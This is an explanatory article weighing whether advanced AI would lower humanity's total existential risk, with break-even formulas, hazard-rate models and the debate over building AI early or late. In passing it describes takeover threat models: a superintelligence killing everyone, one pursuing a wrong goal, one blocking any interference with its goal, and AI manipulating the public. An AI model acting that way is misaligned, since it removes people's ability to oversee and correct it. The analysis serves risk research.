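# Would advanced AI lower humanity's total existential risk? The argument that it removes more danger than it adds

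## What the claim says and how to compare the risks

Many researchers fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. Writers on the subject call a disaster on this scale an existential catastrophe, and the probability of one an existential risk. Some of these researchers also expect a system like this to be humanity's best defence against dangers that do not come from AI, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and weapons not yet invented.

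The claim is that advanced AI would lower humanity's total existential risk by removing more danger than it adds. On this view, AI is dangerous, but humanity was already in danger, and AI could remove much of that older danger. If this is right, humanity is more likely to survive with advanced AI than without it, even if AI is the largest single threat. "Advanced AI" here mostly means superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The protection comes mainly from aligned AI, which reliably pursues what its designers or humanity intend.

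*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind differing opinions on AI risk, found a version of the claim in five speakers' arguments. The argument is that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI can identify, neutralise or solve them, and that it can extend human intelligence to problems people cannot now handle. This is a reason to think that AI could help, but it does not establish how much AI would help or how much danger it would add. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, gave TIME a looser version in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), saying he would be "very worried about society today" if nothing as transformative as AI were on its way. His examples were climate and disease, and most of the harm from either falls well short of ending humanity.

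Four speakers in *Why They Disagree* made a related claim, that AI could carry life that originated on Earth to other worlds. This could happen even if no people survived, so it supports the claim about humanity only if we accept machines as humanity's heirs.

### Catastrophe, hazard and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples of the second kind in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild civilisation and remain foragers. In the other, a totalitarian regime gains permanent power over the whole world. Under this definition, an AI system that ruled over living humans for ever would be an existential catastrophe, but a nuclear war that killed billions would not be one if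 the survivors could recover.

An estimate of existential risk must specify a period, because an 8% risk over a decade implies a much higher yearly risk than 8% over a millennium. Analysts convert between periods using the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far. The survival probability is the chance of getting through the whole period. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, humanity's survival probability is 0.999 for one year and 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, for a century. The existential risk for the century is therefore about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% obtained by adding the yearly risks.

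Some dangers build up with time in this way and others do not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are the standard example. If no one tries to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029, as the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* explains. A step risk comes from a dangerous change that humanity goes through once, and the usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence. Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

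A state risk is a reason to hurry, because every year of exposure adds to the danger. With a step risk, waiting might make the step safer or more dangerous, depending on what people do in the meantime, so there is no general reason to hurry.

Some technologies pose both step and state risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, classed synthetic biology among the step risks, but also worried that it could one day let anyone cause an existential catastrophe. If it did, the step risk of its arrival would be followed by a state risk that lasted as long as that ability remained widespread.

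### Three numbers that people confuse

The most quoted number in this debate is AI risk, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This is usually what people mean by their "p(doom)". Total existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause, including AI. The net effect of AI is the total risk in a world with advanced AI minus the total risk in a world without it.

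If a superintelligence has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, curing every disease would not change that 5%. But it could lower humanity's total existential risk, and therefore AI's net effect on that total. So critics who cite a high p(doom) and defenders who cite a low one are each supplying one input to the comparison.

Suppose that the background risk, meaning existential risk from everything other than AI, is 8% for the coming century, and that AI would cut it to 0.8% while carrying a 5% risk of its own. Total existential risk is then about 5.8% with AI and 8% without it, so AI makes humanity safer by 2.2 percentage points. If AI instead removes only half of the background risk, and its own risk (the p(doom)) is still 5%, the total with AI is 8.8%, and AI makes humanity slightly less safe.

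Ord reasons similarly about war. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. That figure covers war's whole effect on total risk, including its effect on other dangers. Ord calls something that makes other dangers worse a risk factor. Another of his examples is mass unemployment caused by AI, which could strain politics so much that governments handle every other threat worse. AI can therefore raise total risk without directly causing a catastrophe.

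### The break-even rule

A short calculation shows how large the AI risk can be before the claim fails. Let *r* be the background risk over some period if nobody builds advanced AI. Let *q* be the AI risk, and let *f* be the share of *r* that AI removes. The period starts when the AI arrives, because the risk before then is the same whether or not it is built.

Without AI, humanity survives the period with probability 1 − *r*. With AI, it has to survive the AI, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, and also whatever background risk the AI has left in place, which is (1 − *f*)·*r*. The survival probability is the product:

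(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)·*r*)

AI lowers total existential risk when this product is greater than 1 − *r*. Dividing both sides by the second bracket gives

1 − *q* > (1 − *r*) / (1 − (1 − *f*)·*r*)

and rearranging gives the rule:

***q* < *f*·*r* / (1 − (1 − *f*)·*r*)**

This example again uses an invented figure of 8% for *r*. If AI removes all of the background risk, *f* is 1, the denominator is 1, and AI lowers the total as long as *q* is under 8%. If AI removes half, the limit on *q* is 0.04 / 0.96, or about 4.2%. If it removes a quarter, the limit is about 2.1%.

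Conversely, the same rule gives the share of background risk that AI must remove to offset a given AI risk. That share is the odds of an AI catastrophe divided by the odds of a background one, or [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)]. With *q* at 5% and *r* at 8%, AI has to remove about 61% of the background risk to break even. This version is often more useful, because someone who already has a p(doom) can ask whether that much protection is believable.

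McAleese derives full protection from the definition of an aligned superintelligence. He reasons that such an AI would not itself be a danger and, being superintelligent, would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. In the notation here, that sets *f* to 1 whenever the AI does not cause a catastrophe. This is a strong assumption to base on a definition, because an AI could be aligned and very capable while its owners used it for something other than reducing risk, or while other people with other systems went on making weapons.

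The survival probabilities multiply because humanity can end only once. If AI ends it in 2060, no pandemic can end it in 2090. An AI risk of 10% and a background risk of 8% that AI leaves unchanged therefore combine to 17.2%, slightly less than their sum of 18%. McAleese combines three of Ord's estimates (1 in 30, 1 in 30 and 1 in 50) in the same way. They add up to 8.7%, but the combined risk is about 8.4%, which he rounds to 8%.

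The correction is negligible when the risks are small but substantial when they are large. If AI risk and background risk were each 50%, the total would be 75%, and removing the background risk would lower it by only 25 points, because AI would still cause an existential catastrophe in half of all cases. Protection against other dangers is therefore worth less to someone who expects AI to be lethal.

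Multiplying two probabilities usually requires the dangers to be independent, and these are not. McAleese notes that war between great powers could worsen technological competition and so raise AI risk. The rule still holds if (1 − *f*)·*r* is the background risk remaining in cases where AI has not caused a catastrophe. Estimating that number is harder than estimating each risk separately, because the conditions that make AI safe, such as cooperation between governments, may also make war and terrorism less likely.

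### When AI makes the other dangers worse

The arithmetic allows *f* to be negative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes several ways AI could increase existing dangers. AI could help develop deadlier bioweapons and let terrorists obtain them with less expertise. AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. AI manipulation of the public could weaken democracy and lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can reverse.

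If effects like these outweigh the protection, *f* is negative. For example, if AI raises background risk from 8% to 10%, *f* is −0.25 and the limit on *q* falls below zero. Even a system with no chance of turning on humanity would then increase total risk.

A list of harmful mechanisms does not show that *f* is negative, because *f* is a net figure. If an AI helped one terrorist but also gave every hospital an early warning of new pathogens, *f* could be positive or negative. The list does rule out the common shortcut of counting the threats AI might solve and leaving out those it might worsen.

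A pandemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help could count as AI risk, because AI made it possible, or as background risk, because a human chose to start it. The total is the same either way if each case is counted once. But someone who uses a p(doom) that already includes AI-assisted terrorism, and then also subtracts that terrorism from AI's benefits, counts it twice. Here AI risk means catastrophes that AI itself causes, so the terrorist's pandemic belongs with the background risk and reduces *f*.

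### The length of the period

Suppose that AI carries a 10% existential risk and would remove all other dangers. If the background risk is 8% over the first century, AI raises the total risk for that century but may lower it over two centuries. If the hazard rate stays the same, the chance of surviving both centuries without AI is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%, so the background risk is 15.4%, which is higher than the 10% risk from AI.

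| Share of background risk that AI removes | AI risk must be below, over one century (*r* = 8%) | AI risk must be below, over two centuries (*r* = 15.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| Nine tenths | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| Half | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| None, or AI adds to it | No level is low enough | No level is low enough |

A background risk of 8% a century corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.083% a year, or 1 in 1,200. At that rate, an AI that has a 10% chance of destroying humanity but removes all other risk breaks even after about 126 years. If it only halves the hazard rate, it needs about 253 years. Over a thousand years the background risk reaches 57%, so even an AI with a 50% chance of destroying humanity would lower total risk if it removed all other risk. That last result should make readers suspicious of the inputs, with good reason.

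This depends first on the background risk being a state risk. If the 8% comes mainly from step risks, such as the first few years of some new weapon, the danger passes once humanity survives them, so the second century adds little. The AI with a 10% risk then adds more risk than it removes over two centuries as well. McAleese thinks most of the danger outside AI comes from step risks. He estimates that state risks, from asteroids to nuclear war, add only about 0.003% a year.

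The result also assumes that AI poses a risk only once. If each century brings new AI systems with another 10% risk, the AI risk over two centuries is 19%, which is more than the 15.4% it needs to stay below. The protection also has to last, since a defence that fails after fifty years does not reduce the risk in the 150 years that follow. A longer period supports the claim only when the danger from AI comes early and ends, while the other dangers would have continued without AI.

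The comparison so far has been between building advanced AI and never building it. Governments and companies more often choose between building it sooner and building it later, and *q* can change with the timing. According to McAleese, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety research lowers AI risk by more than the year's exposure to other dangers raises total risk. An AI could therefore pass the break-even test today and still be worth delaying, if a later version would pass by a wider margin.

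### Three answers

Some writers conclude that humanity should build advanced AI early, before other dangerous technologies arrive. Others would build it later, after more safety work, and rely on other protection in the meantime. Bostrom leaned towards caution on one part of the question, judging the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to his book. A third group holds that AI adds more danger than it removes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold an extreme version of this view. As Adler summarises it in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone, would be able to, and so would do it. If *q* is that close to 1, AI would raise total risk at any realistic level of background risk.

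The three camps disagree about how large the other risks are, which of them AI could reduce, whether the danger from AI ends once a safe system exists, and whose deaths to count. According to the same guide to Bostrom, concern for people alive today favours faster development, since many of them will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. The break-even rule gives those deaths no weight.

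## The case for building AI before other dangerous technologies

Even people who think advanced AI is dangerous can argue for building it early. They need to believe that someone will eventually build it, that other dangerous technologies are coming too, and that AI could protect people from those technologies but those technologies could not protect people from AI. If they are right, humanity has to survive the arrival of AI whenever it comes, and building it sooner reduces the number of other dangers humanity has to survive first.

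### One gamble or two

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave an early statement of this argument. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will probably have to face its risks at some point. His example of another danger was advanced nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines almost atom by atom and which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could reduce or remove the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

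Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a step risk of 10%, nanotechnology carries one of 5%, and an AI that goes well removes all the danger from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If three such technologies arrive before AI, each with a 5% risk, the total is 22.8%.

Building AI first can lower total risk even if AI is the more dangerous technology. If its step risk were 50%, the total would be 50% with AI first and 52.5% with nanotechnology first. The break-even rule in the previous section compared a world with AI to one that never builds it, but here AI arrives in both worlds, so its risk counts in both. Someone could therefore believe that humanity would be safest without AI and still want it before nanotechnology because a permanent ban seemed hopeless. The benefit of building AI first shrinks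 as AI gets more dangerous, from 4.5 percentage points to 2.5 in these examples.

The argument is much weaker if hurrying makes AI more dangerous. In the example with a 10% AI risk, rushing to build AI first lowers total risk only if AI risk stays below 14.5%.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including nanotechnology and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Building AI first would therefore probably bring nanotechnology sooner. Any protection would depend on who had the technology. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its main goal, so a friendly one could stop people from using nanotechnology to destroy each other. If many governments and companies had AI systems of similar strength, they would all get the dangerous technology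 early, and nobody could prevent its use.

The same power would make a mistake permanent. Bostrom's examples were a superintelligence that serves only its creators, one that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its programmers gave it the wrong goal, and one that creates a world that looks good to us now but has lost something essential to human life. His recommendation therefore depends heavily on superintelligence being developed "with great care".

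Yudkowsky (2006) warned that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The warning opens his draft of a chapter published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". If he is right, care is hard to combine with speed, because developers who wrongly think they understand their system will not know that they need more time.

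### What *Superintelligence* added

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the arguments of Bostrom's 2014 book and sets out his principle of differential technological development. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the existential risks from nature or from other technologies. Superintelligence fits both descriptions, so the principle alone doesn't settle whether to speed it up. We still have to compare the danger it adds with the danger it removes.

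The principle also shows that some technologies should come before AI. Betz's map includes cognitive enhancement, meaning technologies that make people more intelligent. These might add risk by bringing superintelligence closer, but they might also help people learn to control it. A technology that makes AI safer is better to have before AI than after it, even if it carries some danger itself.

The map also contains an argument for starting AI research early. Reducing the risk from superintelligence will take a period of serious preparation. That preparation will begin only when much of society takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has more primitive technology to work with, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more years for preparation. The argument therefore supports starting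 early and then going slowly. Now that a large research effort exists, it gives no reason to finish sooner.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose model comes later in this section, credit the book with an informal version of their main point, that moving faster through a dangerous period can reduce the total danger. But Bostrom judged the state risks of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. If so, waiting a few more years adds little risk, and the case for building AI "as soon as possible" depends mostly on new technologies that might arrive before it.

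### A year of speed against a year of preparation

*Differential Technological Development* (2015) uses a simple model to examine how much more dangerous rushing would have to make AI before rushing stopped being worthwhile. The model comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supports work on global catastrophic risks, and counts only human extinction. The analyst who built it had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took the inputs from a survey of participants at the institute's 2008 conference on such risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points.

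That leaves 14 percentage points for all other risks. The model spreads them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. It also assumes that these risks become negligible once someone has developed advanced AI safely. Each year sooner that AI arrives therefore removes about 0.16 points of other risk. To cancel that gain, AI risk would have to rise from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of 3.29%. Speeding up AI by five years removes about 0.82 points of other risk, and speeding it up by ten years removes about 1.65 points.

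The model does not estimate how much AI risk would really rise, because its author could not find a simple and reasonable way to work that out. The author instead gives an example in which it takes 20 more years of safety research to halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research would then lower AI risk by 0.125 percentage points on average, while each year of waiting would add about 0.164 points of other risk, so going faster would make humanity safer on these numbers.

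The margin is small, though. If the same research took only 15 years to halve AI risk, each year would lower that risk by about 0.167 percentage points, and waiting would be slightly better. Waiting would also be better if AI risk started above about 6.6%, with the other risks unchanged and 20 years still needed to halve AI risk.

The table below shows the break-even increase in AI risk that the author calculated for different estimates of the ratio of AI risk to all other risks. The 0.36 column adds the survey's own ratio, 5 to 14.

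| AI arrives sooner by | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.36 (the survey) | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 5 years | 58.8% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 117.6% | 39.2% | 32.9% | 11.8% | 3.9% | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of the original AI risk, not percentage points. For someone who puts AI risk at 50% and all other risks at 5%, which is the last column, building AI a year sooner is worthwhile only if it raises AI risk by less than 0.06 percentage points, to below 50.06%. It is hard to believe that losing a year of preparation would add so little risk if the danger were that great. At a ratio of 0.1, where AI risk is a tenth of all other risks, building AI a year sooner could raise AI risk by more than a tenth of its original value and still be worthwhile.

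The model's most doubtful assumption is that risk is spread evenly over the century, which the author listed as a limitation. Risks from future technologies look small now, will presumably peak when the technologies arrive, and may then decline as defences improve. In the author's example, advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, in 2060. AI already comes first, so bringing it forward would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. But if nanotechnology were due in 2050 and AI in 2052, bringing AI forward by three years could avoid the entire nanotechnology risk.

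If advanced AI is only a few years away, as many of its developers expect, it will probably arrive before advanced nanotechnology without any extra push. The risk from nanotechnology then gives little reason to speed up AI development. The remaining reason to go faster would be the risk from dangers that already exist or are close, such as nuclear arsenals and engineered pathogens.

The value of preparation is just as uncertain. The author noted that later years of safety research could achieve more or less than earlier ones, and that the work might go better once AI is further along and researchers can see what kind of system they are dealing with. If so, the years just before advanced AI are the most valuable, and a speed-up that removes them would lose more safety progress than the yearly average suggests. But researchers might also run out of useful work long before advanced AI arrives,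 in which case speeding up would lose almost no safety progress.

The assumption that safe AI makes other risks negligible also favours speed. The author thought that with safe AI, biological weapons might become much less threatening, but nuclear and other advanced weapons could still do great damage. If AI removed only half of the remaining risk, speeding it up by a year would gain 0.08 points instead of 0.16, and the example with 20 years of research would favour waiting.

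The model also leaves out who builds AI first and in what conditions. The author suggested that developers are more likely to put safety first when international relations are stable and peaceful, which is a reason to build AI in a calm period if one is available. The model also omits hardware overhang, a stock of powerful computers that already exists when advanced AI arrives and could make it very capable immediately. An earlier AI would have less of this hardware to use.

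The author had little confidence in the survey's estimates and guessed that its respondents were unusually worried about global catastrophes. The author concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress "seems unclear", which still challenged the common view that faster progress obviously raises the risk of extinction.

### Less time at each dangerous level

In Open Philanthropy's model, the other risks depend on time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat them as depending on technology instead. They argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress, though they consider technology as a whole rather than AI in particular.

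In their simplest model, a single number, *A*, represents the overall level of technology, which keeps rising. The hazard rate, δ(*A*), depends only on that level. It might be high when tools for engineering viruses are widespread, and lower at a later level with better vaccines and disease detection. They call the sum of the hazard rate over all future time the cumulative risk, *X*. The probability that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is e^(−*X*), so a cumulative risk of 0.1 means about a 90% chance of survival, and 1 means about 37%.

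The main result comes from adding up the same risk in a different order. Instead of going through the future year by year, we can go through it one level of technology at a time:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) dt = ∫ δ(*A*) × (1 / speed at *A*) d*A*

The time humanity spends at technology level *A* is one divided by technology's speed of advance at that level. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by that time to the cumulative risk. If progress goes twice as fast, humanity still passes through every level but spends half as long at each, and so faces half the cumulative risk.

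If the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the total risk over a century is about 9.5%. If faster progress shortens this dangerous period to 50 years, and humanity is safe afterward, the total risk falls to about 4.9%.

Faster progress can be safer overall even when it makes the near future more dangerous. Suppose the dangerous period has two stages, 50 years at 0.1% risk a year and then 50 years at 0.3%, followed by safety. The total risk is about 18.1%. At double speed, each stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 9.5%. People living through years 26 to 50 would face three times the yearly risk on the faster path, and by year 50 the cumulative risk would be 9.5%, compared with 4.9% on the slower path. But the faster path would then be safe, while the slower one would still have 50 years at 0.3% to come.

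So the benefit depends on humanity eventually reaching a safe stage, and other writers dispute that it will. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even then, a temporary acceleration does not reduce the chance of permanent survival, because that chance was already zero. It can still bring the catastrophe forward, which counts against acceleration for anyone who cares about when humanity ends as well as whether it does.

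### Why stopping is fatal in the model

If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any existential risk, that risk persists every year. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

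This argument counts against stopping for ever, but much less against a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk by more than that. If humanity has no safe stage ahead of it, stagnation can be the better choice for everyone who cares about the next few thousand years. The paper notes that a civilisation that stops at a low level of technology could have a very low hazard rate and so a very long life expectancy, though it cannot last for ever.

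### How wealth buys safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, hoping for this to reverse looks naive. Their second model does give a reason, because in it technology makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety.

In this model, a government-like planner chooses at each moment what share of possible consumption people get to consume. People give up the rest for safety, either through spending on measures such as pandemic detection or through bans on profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is a constant times *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share that people consume. The exponent α sets how much new technology adds to the danger, and β sets how much giving up consumption reduces it.

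Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend all the new wealth on safety, *x* and the hazard rate both fall by half. Humanity can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, as long as β is larger than α. Otherwise, people can only stay safe by consuming less and less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat as another way of destroying civilisation.

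Poor societies in the model spend nothing on safety, because extra consumption matters greatly to them and the future they would protect is worth less. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate, which had been rising, eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the Kuznets curve in economics, in which a problem gets worse and then better as a country develops.

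In this model, whether the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on γ, a feature of people's preferences that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as they get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls quickly and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Catastrophe is certain if γ is exactly 1, because the hazard rate falls too slowly, or if γ is below 1, because the rate settles above zero. The model uses a γ of 1.5, taken from the usual range of estimates in macroeconomics. Economists normally estimate γ from saving, work and attitudes to financial risk.

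Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year and let it start falling about 25 years from now. With these values, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since they chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see.

In the simulation, a sudden jump that moves all technology forward by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Advanced AI that produced this jump would make humanity safer only if its own step risk were below about 1.1%. An AI that took humanity straight to complete safety could carry a step risk of up to 35% and still do more good than harm. So the model supports accepting a large risk from AI only if AI would end most of the danger, not just speed up growth.

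This argument assumes that the planner makes the best possible trade between safety and consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real governments do far less about existential risk than they should, even by ordinary standards that give little weight to distant generations. Faster growth improves safety less if governments do not spend the new wealth on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing progress would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

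### Speeding up AI alone

The result that speed reduces risk applies when all the technologies that affect the danger speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails, where danger grows with technology but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Humanity may survive for ever if technology grows slowly enough for safety measures to stay ahead of the danger, but if technology speeds up past a certain point, they fall behind and the chance of permanent survival drops to zero.

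Racing to build superintelligence could be a case like this. Suppose making AI safe takes twenty years, and more money or better computers would not shorten that. Building a powerful system in ten years instead of twenty would then leave humanity with only half of the safety research done. But if AI systems can do the safety research themselves, safety research and capabilities could speed up together, and the original result would be closer to the truth.

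Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does not directly support building AI before other technologies, because its main result is about moving faster through technologies in the same order, while Bostrom argues for changing the order. The two arguments connect if superintelligence would speed up everything else, as Bostrom expected. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more to address pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

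### When the danger comes from the change itself

So far the model has covered only state risk, but the main danger from superintelligence is a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner tried a version in which the hazard rate also depends on how fast technology is advancing. A number called ζ (zeta) sets how strongly speed affects the hazard rate. If ζ is 0, speed has no effect. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2.

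The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 years at 0.1% a year, which carries a total risk of 9.5%. In every row, progress goes twice as fast and the dangerous period lasts 50 years.

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk over the 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% a year | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% a year | 6.8% |
| 1 | 0.20% a year | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.40% a year | 18.2% |

Without a policy response, faster progress reduces total risk when ζ is below 1, has no effect when ζ is exactly 1, and increases total risk when ζ is above 1. When ζ is 1, each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with the same chance of disaster however quickly the pulls come. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his model of AI risk, so in his model the decision to stop matters but the speed of progress does not.

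People who want more time for safety research are in effect claiming that ζ is above 1 for AI. They believe that approaching superintelligence faster makes the step itself more dangerous, because developers understand less about their systems when they take it. The paper doesn't show whether they are right about AI. The result about stopping also changes if ζ is above 0. Complete stagnation is then the safest path, because humanity never takes the later, more dangerous steps.

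In the model, good policy widens the conditions under which acceleration reduces risk. Once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before that point, where the simulation places the present day, the limit is still 1. The higher limit also depends on safety measures that cost no more to cover many dangers than to cover one. Testing sewage for new viruses is such a measure because it protects against every laboratory that might release one, whereas protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory. The paper notes that its formula exaggerates the savings from shared protection, and that acceleration might not reduce risk in other plausible models.

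### Who makes the case in public

Most of the careful versions of this argument come from people who take AI risk seriously. Public optimists more often say that AI is not very dangerous in the first place, so they don't need to weigh its danger against anything. *Why They Disagree* shows this in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which covers technology and science. The paper used several language models to analyse the interviews and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The five speakers mentioned earlier argued, in six chains of reasoning, that AI would solve humanity's other existential threats. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and eight argued that the real danger is human misuse of AI, not AI acting on its own.

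The study also counted five speakers who said that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and conflict involving AI are more credible threats than an AI takeover and should get attention first. Unlike people who argue for building AI first, these speakers did not claim that AI would reduce those threats. Someone could agree with them and conclude that governments should spend more on preventing pandemics, without taking a view on how fast to build AI.

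Among public figures who favour building AI, Hassabis comes close to the argument when he says how worried he would be without AI on the way. His company, Google DeepMind, is part of one of the world's largest technology firms. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, defended rapid technological progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that readers might take the manifesto to say that society should never give up much consumption for safety. They reject that view as a reading of their own results, because one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

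Aschenbrenner has a commercial interest as well. The paper lists him as affiliated with both Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm focused on AI. The paper had support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which have all worked on or funded efforts to reduce existential risk.

These interests do not make the argument wrong, and anyone can check its mathematics. They matter more for the inputs that nobody can measure, such as how much an extra year of preparation would reduce AI risk. A small change in that number can reverse the answer, and a person who profits from faster AI has a reason to choose the lower value. In the podcast study, technology executives were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, but no more likely to reach optimistic ones. The first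 difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that outlook differs between professions.

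## The case for building AI later and using other protection meanwhile

A person can agree that aligned AI would protect humanity from pandemics, wars and future weapons, and still want to build it later. The risk from building AI may fall every year as researchers learn to control it, while the other dangers may be small in any single year. If so, humanity is more likely to survive by waiting for a safer AI and finding other protection in the meantime.

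### When waiting stops paying

A short piece of calculus shows how long to wait. It needs three simplifications: an aligned superintelligence ends all other existential risk, a misaligned one causes extinction, and humanity can build one whenever it decides to. Let *q*(*t*) be the AI risk if the launch happens in year *t*, and let *S*(*t*) be the probability that humanity is still alive in that year. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, so its chance of success is

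*S*(*t*) × (1 − *q*(*t*))

Waiting changes both factors. The first shrinks each year by the background hazard rate, δ. The second grows as safety research lowers *q*. The product rises for as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks:

(yearly fall in *q*) / (1 − *q*) > δ

Humanity should launch AI when the relative gain in safety from waiting equals the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose AI risk is 10% and another year of research would cut it to 9%. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1.1%. Waiting is worthwhile unless the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year is more than about 1.1%.

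If AI risk falls exponentially at a rate λ (lambda), the yearly fall in *q* is λ*q*. Setting λ*q* equal to δ(1 − *q*) and rearranging gives the AI risk that humanity should accept at launch:

***q* at launch = δ / (δ + λ)**

If the background risk δ is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls at a rate λ of 10% a year, humanity should launch advanced AI once AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If AI risk starts at 10%, that takes about 23 years. Total risk, including the background risk during the wait, is then about 3.3%, compared with 10% for launching at once. If δ is 1% a year instead, humanity should launch when AI risk reaches about 9%.

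| Background hazard rate (δ) | Acceptable AI risk if λ is 2% a year | If λ is 10% a year | If λ is 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% a year | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

Faster safety research lowers the acceptable level of AI risk, because each further year of waiting reduces AI risk by more, but it can still shorten the wait. If other existential risks (δ) are 0.1% a year and AI risk starts at 10%, the wait is about 37 years when safety research reduces AI risk at a rate (λ) of 2% a year, and about 11 years when the rate is 30%.

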